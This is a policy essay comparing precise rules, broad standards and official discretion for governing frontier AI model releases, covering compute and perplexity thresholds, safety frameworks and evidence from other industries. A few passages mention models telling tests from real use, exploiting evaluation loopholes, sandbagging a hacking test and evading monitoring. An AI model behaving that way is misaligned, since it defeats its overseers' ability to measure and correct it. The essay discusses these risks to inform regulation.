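# Rules, standards and discretionary enforcement in the oversight of frontier AI developers

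## Three ways to govern a model release

Frontier AI developers, or "labs", are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Governments increasingly want a say over when and how these companies release new models, and they have three broad ways to get it. A legislature or agency can write precise rules in advance. It can impose a broad duty, such as taking reasonable care, and leave courts or regulators to decide later what that duty required. Or it can give officials the power to allow, delay or block each release.

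The choice of approach affects what a lab gains from different kinds of spending. A lab can spend money on making a model less dangerous or on looking careful to whoever is checking, and a badly designed law may reward both equally.

### What a release is

Releasing a model means widening access to it, usually in steps. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, but four are enough for most legal questions. A new model usually starts in internal use, where the company's staff run it, often to write code or help build the next model. The company may then offer a limited preview to selected customers or security researchers. With general access, anyone can use the model through a website or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests), but the model stays on the company's servers. Access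 is widest when the company publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model without the company's knowledge.

Some of these steps are much easier to undo than others. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures, lists releasing a hosted model to a few selected users first, because the company can then update or shut down every copy if a problem appears. A company that lets the public download the weights cannot recall those copies.

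The law long treated internal use of a model as no release at all. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reported that companies sometimes use models internally long before the public sees them, and may have commercial reasons to keep their best ones internal permanently. It found no governance of that use at the time, whereas chemical, nuclear and aviation firms face strict controls on dangerous products well before any sale. The gap has since narrowed a little. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as measures that require private periodic reports. But according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), working systems can still escape regulation because the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment"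 is blurred, and regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for governments to be involved. It argues that market pressure leads labs to spend too little on safety, since much of any damage would fall on outsiders and could exceed what the lab is able to pay, and that democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology likely to transform society. But deciding when to act is difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for firm data may leave the public exposed. In 2025 several labs added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological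 weapons. The labs made those decisions themselves, and most risk management of this kind is still voluntary.

### A rule, a standard and an official's decision

Suppose a legislature worries about models that can break into computer systems, and wants labs to test for that ability before release. It could write the duty in any of these (invented) forms:

- Rule: "A developer may not release a model that solves more than 30 of the 100 problems in the government's hacking test."
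- Standard: "A developer must take reasonable care to find out whether a model could help people break into computer systems, and to prevent such help."
- Discretion: "A developer may not release a model until the Secretary of Commerce has approved its hacking tests."

A bright-line rule is a requirement that the lawmaker defines in advance, so that anyone can tell from a few facts whether a company met it. A standard is a broad duty whose specific content is decided by whoever applies it, at the time they apply it. Regulation that relies mainly on standards is often called "principles-based". Schuett and colleagues give the example of driving, where a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Under the standard, the driver first judges what is reasonable, and an official or court checks that judgement case by case.

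Under case-by-case discretion, officials can allow, delay or block a particular release on their own judgement, with few binding criteria. The boundary between discretion and a standard is not sharp, since a regulator applying a vaguely worded standard also has a good deal of freedom. But a court that finds a lab careless has to connect its finding to the idea of reasonable care and to earlier cases, whereas the Secretary in the example could refuse approval because the tests were poor, because an ally objected, or for no stated reason.

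Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separates how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. Either can be simple or detailed. The hacking rule could run to fifty pages, with different limits for models that have internet access or special tools, and still be a rule, because a lab could read all of it before training began.

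### Precision, timing and who decides

Arguments about AI regulation often treat "licensing" as another word for official discretion, and "rules" as another word for fines after the event. But how precise a duty is and when someone applies it are separate choices, as the hacking example shows:

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Precise duty | The agency must license any model that scores 30 or less | The agency fines a lab that released a model scoring 31 or more |
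| Broad duty | The agency licenses a model once the lab has shown reasonable care | After an attack, a court decides whether the lab took reasonable care |

Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it. An official who must license every model scoring 30 or less has almost no discretion, but licensing criteria are usually less precise than that. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver, a law professor at Boston University, argued that they tend to be vaguer than prohibitions because they serve to predict future conduct and often concern large, complicated matters, such as the entry of a new competitor into a market. He expected more precision where officials make very many small decisions, as with driving licences. Frontier models involve few decisions, with a lot at stake in each. On Diver's reasoning, an AI licensing law would tend towards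 vague criteria unless its drafters worked against that.

The legislature can settle the content of a duty itself, or leave it to an agency, a court, an outside auditor or, in the first instance, the lab. Some legal texts divide the job. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares several definitions of the models that a law covers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, no longer in force, described dangerous capabilities in broad terms and told the Commerce Department to set and update technical conditions for its reporting duties. Until the department did so, those duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change its computing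 threshold from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed its other condition, a training cost above $100 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can amend that figure and can also decide to cover a model below it. The EU definition therefore combines a rule, a broad description and some discretion.

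A precise rule also does not settle how officials will enforce it. A speed limit is clear, but a police officer still chooses which car to stop. Diver noted that agencies write internal rules for their staff, which set priorities among commands that look absolute from outside and occasionally contradict them. Agencies with limited staff need such priorities, and American courts have mostly left them alone. Enforcement becomes a problem when it is selective, meaning that officials treat similar conduct differently for reasons unrelated to the purpose of the law. Even under a precise rule, an agency could fine a lab whose model scored 31 and whose chief executive had criticised the government, and overlook a friendlier lab whose model scored 45.

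Waivers are another source of discretion. Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, in *Unrules*, use the title term for decisions to lift or narrow an obligation through waivers, exemptions and exceptions. These decisions can spare a firm a pointless burden, but they can also give business undue influence over the law. Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, points out that lawmakers can hardly do without them, because broad rules are bound to work badly in some cases. But discretion also dilutes the advantages of rules and invites abuse. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, accepts some softening of rigid rules as legitimate revision.

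### Diver's three tests of a legal text

Diver used three criteria to judge how precise a rule should be. A rule's wording is transparent if its words have well-defined and widely accepted meanings, accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without excessive effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

Diver's example was the retirement of airline pilots. A rule that nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after turning 60 is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous younger ones in the air. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems to match the purpose, but different people will interpret it differently. Tables that combine factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight could be both objective and accurate, but they would be hard to use. Adding exceptions to the age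 rule doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to define them. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots is vague again, while Diver's mock alternative, that the pilot can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, is clear but irrelevant to flying safely.

Much the same is true of the hacking duty. The limit of 30 problems is clear and easy to apply for anyone who can run the test. Its weak point is congruence, since a model might fail to solve the test problems and still greatly help a criminal with a different target. "Reasonable care" seems closer to the purpose but leaves a lab less sure whether it complies. Requiring the Secretary's approval gives a lab no guidance on what would be good enough, though the lab can easily tell whether it has approval.

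Diver also warned against judging a text by its words alone. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the vague version would be just as transparent and crude as the age limit. Something similar could happen if all the labs came to read "reasonable care" as "run the same benchmark as everyone else". He suggested an imperfect and expensive check, which is to give hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who must follow a rule and measure how often they agree with each other, how long they take, and how often their answers match the drafter's. There are so few labs that a regulator could afford to test most of the people who would have to follow the rule.

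The tests conflict, so the right mix depends on which mistakes cost most. Where violations are easy to hide, as in the transport of hazardous chemicals, Diver favoured clear rules. Where misclassifying a case does great damage, he expected sensible policymakers to prefer flexible or intricate ones. Frontier AI seems to fit both descriptions. Internal use is easy to conceal, and a wrong decision about a powerful model could be very costly in either direction. (Precision also shifts expense between writing a law and applying it, which is a large part of the case for fixed rules.)

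### Real safety investment

Real safety investment is spending that lowers the chance or size of harm, whether or not a regulator can see it. Suppose two labs have models that score 45 on the hacking test. One lab trains its model to stop giving useful help with break-ins of any kind, while the other trains its model to fail at the particular sorts of problem in the test. Both models now score 25, so both labs may release them, but the regulator cannot tell from the scores that only the first model has become safer.

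A low score can mislead even when the lab is honest. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Compute thresholds have a related weakness, because they use training compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions based on layers of proxies can easily stop serving their purpose. It cites Goodhart's law that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

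Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a document that describes how a developer will manage risks as its models become more capable. Outsiders can read these frameworks, but they can't easily tell whether staff follow them in the week before a launch.

If the worst accidents are rare, accident records won't reliably show which lab is safer. Suppose a careful lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless rival has a 2% chance. After five years, the careful lab has about a 95% chance of a clean record, and the rival has about a 90% chance. Most likely both records will be clean, and nobody will be able to tell from them that the rival is twice as dangerous.

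### What other industries can teach

Regulators have little experience with frontier AI, so much of the evidence has to come from other industries. Financial regulators combine numerical capital requirements with supervision, in which examiners continually inspect banks and can demand changes. But they oversee thousands of banks and can learn from decades of bank failures. US firearms law relies on technical definitions and on licences for tens of thousands of dealers. Firearms change slowly, and researchers can count the harms every year. In telecoms, the Federal Communications Commission grants licences under a broad "public interest" standard. Some telecoms firms are very large, but the usual harms are high prices and poor service.

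The small number of labs may be the most awkward difference. Schuett and colleagues note that only a handful of developers can be at the frontier at any time. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that watches how firms behave, infers their costs and then sets the standard. In this model, firms that are large relative to their market choose their behaviour strategically to influence the standard. They can't do this with a rule fixed beforehand, although they can still lobby the people who write it. Averages from thousands of small banks or gun shops are little help in predicting how a company with that much influence will behave.

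AI also changes faster. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and models have since gone well past that. A rule that fits one generation of models may be out of date before researchers can gather enough cases to study it. The most serious harms from AI may also be rare and very large, so a policy that cuts routine violations in another industry might not prevent them.

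Findings from these industries are therefore better evidence of how people respond to rules, inspectors and penalties than of how large the effects would be at an AI lab. The US government's control of model releases in 2026 is a closer comparison, but it covers only a few companies and less than a year.

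## The case for fixed rules

People who favour fixed rules want a lab to be able to find out, before it spends money on a model, what it must do to release it. Labs in the United States could not find this out in June 2026. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody knew the requirements for approval, and that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it.

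President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month which set up a testing programme for frontier models. The order is officially voluntary, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points to a clause denying that it authorises any mandatory licensing. Ball argued that it had created a licensing system anyway. The administration had since cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. (Ball is not a neutral observer: The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* covers Ball's move to the company to build a policy team.)

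Uncertainty about what officials want can weaken a lab's reasons to invest in safety. Suppose a lab could work for two months on making its model refuse hacking requests more reliably. If a rule allows a score of up to 30 on the government's hacking test, the lab can run the test as it works to see how much remains to be done. If nobody knows what officials want, the work may gain the lab nothing, and it might do better to spend the money on lobbyists.

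Fixed rules also give officials less room to favour some labs over others. An official who must license every model scoring 30 or less cannot delay a qualifying model from an unpopular lab without visibly breaking the law. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected that the 2026 process would not be entirely fair and that Anthropic would face more suspicion than its rivals. This was a forecast, but a lab in Anthropic's position would have had trouble proving unfair treatment because there was no published requirement to measure it against.

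A judge who knows little about AI can still check whether a score was above 30. *The Off Switch*, a commentary by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka on the June shutdown of Fable, notes that the government gave Anthropic no formal findings to contest.

Small companies may gain most from published rules. According to *fable 6 the return of the king*, a post on the forum LessWrong, by July a release probably needed sign-off from the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and perhaps others. The post quotes Tim Hwang's joke that people should go into debt, if necessary, to study the psychology of Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. A large lab can hire people who already know Lutnick. A start-up with 20 staff probably can't, but it could read a published rule. This advantage shrinks if the rule is 200 pages long and the start-up needs a law firm to follow it.

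### When a rule is worth writing

Precise rules are expensive to write well because the lawmaker has to find out in advance which conduct is desirable. A standard costs less to write because it postpones that research. But everyone subject to the standard must then work out what it requires, usually with paid advice, and a court or agency must work it out again when it judges a case. In Kaplow's analysis, rules are therefore worth the expense when the same situation recurs often, since the lawmaker does the research once and everybody uses the result. If situations are rare and differ from one another, much of the research may be wasted.

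Kaplow also expected people to follow rules more closely than standards, because people who can learn what the law requires with little effort or expense are more likely to consider it when they decide what to do.

Frontier AI involves few releases, which makes the case for rules harder to make. Suppose five labs each release two models a year, for a total of 40 releases over four years. The costs here are invented. Writing a rule costs $30 million and writing a standard costs $2 million. For each release, the lab and the regulator together spend $0.5 million applying the rule, or $2.5 million applying the standard.

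| | Writing | Applying to 40 releases | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that lasts four years | $30m | $20m | $50m |
| Standard | $2m | $100m | $102m |
| Rule rewritten from scratch every year | $120m | $20m | $140m |

The rule costs about half as much as the standard if it lasts, but more if new kinds of model make it useless after a year. On these numbers, a rule has to last about 18 months to be worth writing. But with 1,000 releases a year, even a rule rewritten annually would cost far less than the standard, at about $2.1 billion against $10 billion.

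The result depends a good deal on the cost of each revision. If the agency could update the rule every six months for $5 million, instead of rewriting it from scratch, the four-year total would be $85 million and the rule would cost less than the standard. The standard could also get cheaper, because early decisions serve as precedents for later ones.

Defenders of rules can better reply that administrative costs are small compared with the money at stake in each release. Suppose a new model earns a lab $10 million a day more than the old one, and that labs unsure of the requirements wait two weeks longer before each release. Across ten releases a year, the delays would cost the labs $1.4 billion, while the most expensive option in the table costs $35 million a year. If advance guidance removed even a tenth of that delay, it would pay for itself at least four times over.

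This argument is sound but incomplete. Part of the labs' loss is not a loss to society, because some customers would use a rival's model in the meantime. High stakes also make a bad rule more costly. A rule that delays a harmless model by two weeks costs its developer the same $140 million, and one that lets a dangerous model through could cost the public far more. The large sums therefore justify spending heavily on working out the requirements before labs make their plans, but they don't show that a single number can express those requirements.

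### The numbers already in AI law

The fixed rules already in AI law mostly determine which companies the law covers and when they must report. The most common is a threshold for training compute, such as 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California's SB 53. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the EU's threshold and well below California's.

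A lab can calculate its training compute before training starts, and outsiders can verify the figure. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists both among the advantages of compute thresholds. LawAI, the institute behind the paper, told a California working group that compute is an excellent initial filter, but that laws should combine it with exemptions and tiered requirements and name a capable body to keep the definition up to date.

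SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers above the compute threshold to publish a safety framework only if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This revenue cut-off spares small companies some paperwork, and anyone with access to a company's accounts can check whether the company exceeds it. But it would also exempt a new lab that had raised billions from investors and did not yet have a product to sell.

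Reporting deadlines are just as easy to apply. Under SB 53, a developer above the law's compute threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model has met the Act's own compute threshold.

None of these numbers defines how safe a model has to be. A lab could know that the law covers it, meet every deadline, and still not know whether its hacking safeguards were good enough. These rules therefore do little to address Ball's complaint, which was about the requirements for approval.

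### Miscounting compute

Developers can work around even a simple count of operations, as banks and gun makers have done with the precise rules that apply to them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) examines what a developer could leave out of the count. The main loophole is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher" model. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher and another 3 × 10^25 to train a smaller model on its outputs. If only the second training run counted, the smaller model would fall below California's threshold, even though much of its ability came from the first.

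Casper and colleagues say that guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would let developers leave the teacher model out of their accounting, while draft guidelines from the European Commission would count it. They also cite V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the cost of training R1, a more powerful model whose outputs DeepSeek used to train V3.

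Labs might also leave discarded training branches out of their computing totals, or publish a half-finished model and then build on it as a free public resource. Casper and colleagues would count all the computing a developer does in developing the final system. They would exempt open resources, except perhaps those the same developer had released in the previous six months or so, and would require itemised accounts that an auditor can check.

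Casper and colleagues make one exception to counting compute toward a threshold, for work done only to reduce risks to society. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and training it to refuse criminal requests both use compute, so if this work counted, a lab just below the threshold could stay there by doing less of it. Because labs could relabel ordinary development as safety work, they would have to justify each exemption in writing. An auditor would have to judge those justifications, which brings some discretion back into a rule meant to avoid it. The exemption would matter little to the largest labs, whose models are likely to be above the threshold whether or not safety work counts.

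Cost thresholds can help if crossing either a cost threshold or a compute threshold is enough to trigger regulation, as Casper and colleagues recommend. A lab can reduce its compute by using human-written data, which is expensive but uses none, or reduce its costs by using machine-generated data, which is cheap but uses a lot of compute. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 applied only when both thresholds were crossed, so a lab could have avoided it by staying below one of them.

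Even the most accurate count of training compute would miss improvements in method. If researchers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, a fixed threshold no longer covers it. An early version of SB 1047 dealt with this by also covering models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That clause would have stayed useful for longer than a fixed threshold, but a lab could not have applied it by simple arithmetic.

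Thresholds can also miss gains that come after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that new laws were based on the assumption that capability came from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to "reasoning", where a model does more computation while it answers. Caputo's premise that pretraining might be reaching its limits has since proved wrong, at least for OpenAI. The warning about reasoning has proved more accurate. SB 53 counts the compute used in later stages of training, but not the compute a finished model uses to answer questions.

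### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit based on what training achieves instead of how much computing it uses. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that labs should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A model gives a probability to every token that might come next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

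OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that labs agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The agreement would specify a concrete milestone, such as a successor to current tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

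Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their plan, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

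The proposal is for an agreement among labs, but a government could write the same limit into law. It has one clear attraction for anyone who wants to reward real safety work: a lab that wanted to train a stronger model would first have to get better at monitoring the models it had. This works only if the milestone is hard to fake. Perplexity also picks up gains in efficiency that a compute threshold misses. That was why one METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred it to compute alone. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

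Any such limit might need frequent revision. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The sudden acceleration may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI's test uses only a small amount of code, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

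Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

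| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model by this index. The index is Anthropic's own, and Kaplan works for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. But Mowshowitz, who welcomed OpenAI's proposal, drew much the same conclusion from OpenAI's data. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although almost three years separate them, so nearly all the progress between them must have come from later stages of training.

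Kaplan's second objection is that a lab can shift its score by changing how it organises training or formats the test. Under a ceiling, the lab would want a worse prediction score than its model could achieve. It might, for example, leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach the model code afterwards, which would raise the loss on a code test without making the finished model much weaker.

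Even if nobody cheated, differences in how labs measure loss would make their results hard to compare. Each lab measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the loss curves. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, the one that divides it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90 and the one that divides it into 1,200 scores 0.75. Labs could fix this particular problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and using a shared test text.

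The third drawback is harder to fix. If a rule bars labs from improving pretraining beyond some point, they will probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A lab could then follow the rule exactly while taking greater risks than before.

Kaplan would track several measures together, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the labs. Several measures would be harder to game than one. But a model could score low on one and high on another, so a fixed rule would have to specify in advance which measure takes precedence.

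## The case for broad standards

A fixed rule works well only if its author knows beforehand which measurements matter. People who favour broad standards doubt that anyone knows this about frontier AI yet. Schuett and colleagues recount that in 2024 labs mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests by training them on human ratings of their answers. New research then suggested that altering how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might work better. A law requiring labs to use human ratings would have kept them investing in what may have been the weaker method.

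Under a duty to take reasonable care, a lab could have switched methods without waiting for anyone to amend the law. It would also have had to work out for itself which method was better. Labs are well placed to do that because they employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay much higher salaries than other research institutions, and can give their staff unrestricted access to the models.

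Broad duties can also cover dangers that only the lab knows about. Suppose a model scores 25 on the government's hacking test, but staff discover that it is very good at a kind of break-in the test leaves out. Under a law that only sets a limit of 30, the lab may release the model anyway, but a duty of reasonable care would make the discovery a reason to hold it back. A lab that trained its model to fail the particular problems in the test would also struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. But the duty works in these cases only if someone outside the lab learns what its staff knew, and it might tempt managers not to look very hard. The duty therefore has to include taking care to find out what a model can do.

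### How precise each duty should be

Schuett and colleagues recommend broad principles for some duties but not all. They decide how precise each duty can be by asking how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely the companies' interests match the public's. The government can write a detailed rule for a well-understood risk with a known remedy. If companies' interests differ sharply from the public's, the government should either prescribe their conduct or watch closely how they interpret a principle.

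A second question is whether the legislature, an agency or a standards body should fill in the detail. The answer depends on each body's expertise, how quickly it can update its work, its incentives, and whether anyone can supervise it. For example, a standards body dominated by companies might mostly want compliance to be cheap, while an agency that cares only about avoiding accidents might ignore the harm to innovation.

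They then apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023:

| Practice | Suggested precision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policies linking safeguards to a model's abilities | Low | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which abilities |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Low | Testing methods are new and change quickly |
| Reporting information about models | High | It is fairly clear what governments should ask for |
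| Protecting model weights from theft | Medium | Details vary, but security agencies have relevant experience |
| Letting outsiders report vulnerabilities | High for ordinary software flaws, lower for flaws specific to AI | Software companies already have established programmes |
| Marking AI-generated material | Fairly high | Other fields have standards to adapt |
| Research on AI risks | Low | Researchers disagree about priorities |
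| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Low | The best techniques will probably change |
| Checking training data | Low | Nobody knows the full range of dangers in a dataset |

On this assessment, governments can already specify precisely what labs must disclose, but mostly not how safe a model must be. Existing law is similar, in that its firm numbers concern coverage and deadlines.

A rule that sets a fixed score on a hacking test depends on how well each model is tested. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Drawing out everything a model can do is called elicitation, and the best method can differ a lot between models. A lab's staff usually know what works on their own model. An official who runs the same test on every model could therefore badly underestimate some of them.

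Schuett and colleagues advise governments to begin with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", to supervise closely how labs meet them, and to build expertise quickly. Before releasing a system, a lab might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Officials would need powers to investigate and to correct bad practice, and some might work permanently in the labs' offices. Independent testers would check important claims. As good practice emerged and regulators learned more, the government would replace some of the principles with rules.

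American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It started with detailed rules and became more principle-based from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and operators had come to find them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology, whereas in AI the companies know more than the regulators. This difference helps to explain why nuclear regulation started with detailed rules.

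Their advice depends on seven assumptions, which they list openly:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Labs are best placed to invent better ones.
- Labs' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators are nevertheless better at judging a lab's practices than at writing detailed rules.
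- Labs can cope with legal uncertainty.

If any of these is wrong, they accept that more rules might be better.

They acknowledge that the assumption about labs' incentives supports the case for rules as well as the case for principles. A company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle honestly may also look for loopholes in a rule. They recommend close oversight to address this, so a government that adopted the principles but neglected the oversight would not be following their advice.

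I would put most weight on the claim that judging is easier than writing.

An official who could not design a good hacking test may still notice that a lab forgot to give its model internet access, but is less likely to catch subtler faults. The lab writes the safety case to persuade and knows more than the official, who may have no way to tell that a model detected the test and underperformed. Large labs can afford the uncertainty that broad standards create, but it still affects what they spend money on.

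### When a broad duty is easier to predict

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, argued in *Rules and Principles* (*Australian Journal of Legal Philosophy*, 2002) that principles are more predictable than rules when the conduct being regulated is complex, changing and worth a lot of money. He accepted the usual argument that rules provide certainty for conduct that is simple and stable and involves no great economic interests. Companies with large sums at stake search for gaps between rules, and lawmakers fill the gaps with more rules. Eventually the rules overlap and conflict, and it becomes hard to guess which of them an official will apply. Braithwaite preferred binding principles illustrated by non-binding rules, with regular discussion between regulators and companies about what the principles mean.

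The evidence for broad standards comes largely from nursing homes. Australia introduced 31 broad standards for them in 1987, including a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. American inspectors had to check most homes against more than a thousand federal and state regulations. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, expected the Australian standards to be hopelessly unreliable. To test this, they sent an experienced nurse into homes alongside the official team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team rated each home separately on a three-point scale, without discussing the standards.

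They agreed far more than the researchers had expected. On the homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes. Their total scores had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect consistency. American studies that compared two inspections of the same home found much less agreement about violations:

| Where | Homes | Time between inspections | Violations that both teams cited |
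|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | 8% |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | 25% of those on the first team's list |

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also watched 44 American inspections and 59 Australian ones, which helped them explain the difference. American inspectors could not keep a thousand regulations in mind, so they forgot many of them and used a few favourites repeatedly. They often decided first that something was wrong and then searched for a regulation to cite. The same problem could produce no violations, one or three, depending on how hard they searched. One team found food problems so serious that it wanted a specialist to examine them later, so it marked every dietary standard as met. The large number of rules had therefore increased the inspectors' discretion. The Australian teams had only 31 standards, so they could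 discuss each one, and they had to explain each rating to the home's managers.

However, the figures from the two countries are not directly comparable. Suppose two inspectors check 100 rules and each reports ten violations, five of them the same. They agree on 90 of the rules (85 passes and five violations), but only five of the 15 reported violations appear on both lists. Agreement on ratings therefore tends to be higher than overlap between violations. This can't explain the whole gap, since Australian homes failed many of the standards fairly often and the raters agreed about failures as well as passes. But the Australian study compared raters only within the same state, and the researchers' fieldwork suggested serious inconsistency between states.

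A country can have standards and consistent inspection and still have many bad nursing homes. Sheehy (2019), in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis in regulation*, reports that Australian inspectors failed 45 of the 72 homes run by one large company. Those failures came decades after the original study and don't test its findings.

The Australian standards also had support that a new AI law would lack. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated them, and 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on what the standards meant. Breedon, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, contrasts AI with the legal profession, where most solicitors share a sense of acceptable conduct. AI developers may not, though Breedon still thinks principles may be the "least worst option". Black (2008) argues in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*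 that principles can build trust between regulators and companies but need some trust to work at all. With only a few labs to oversee, a regulator could at least hold the necessary discussions.

### Making companies write their own plans

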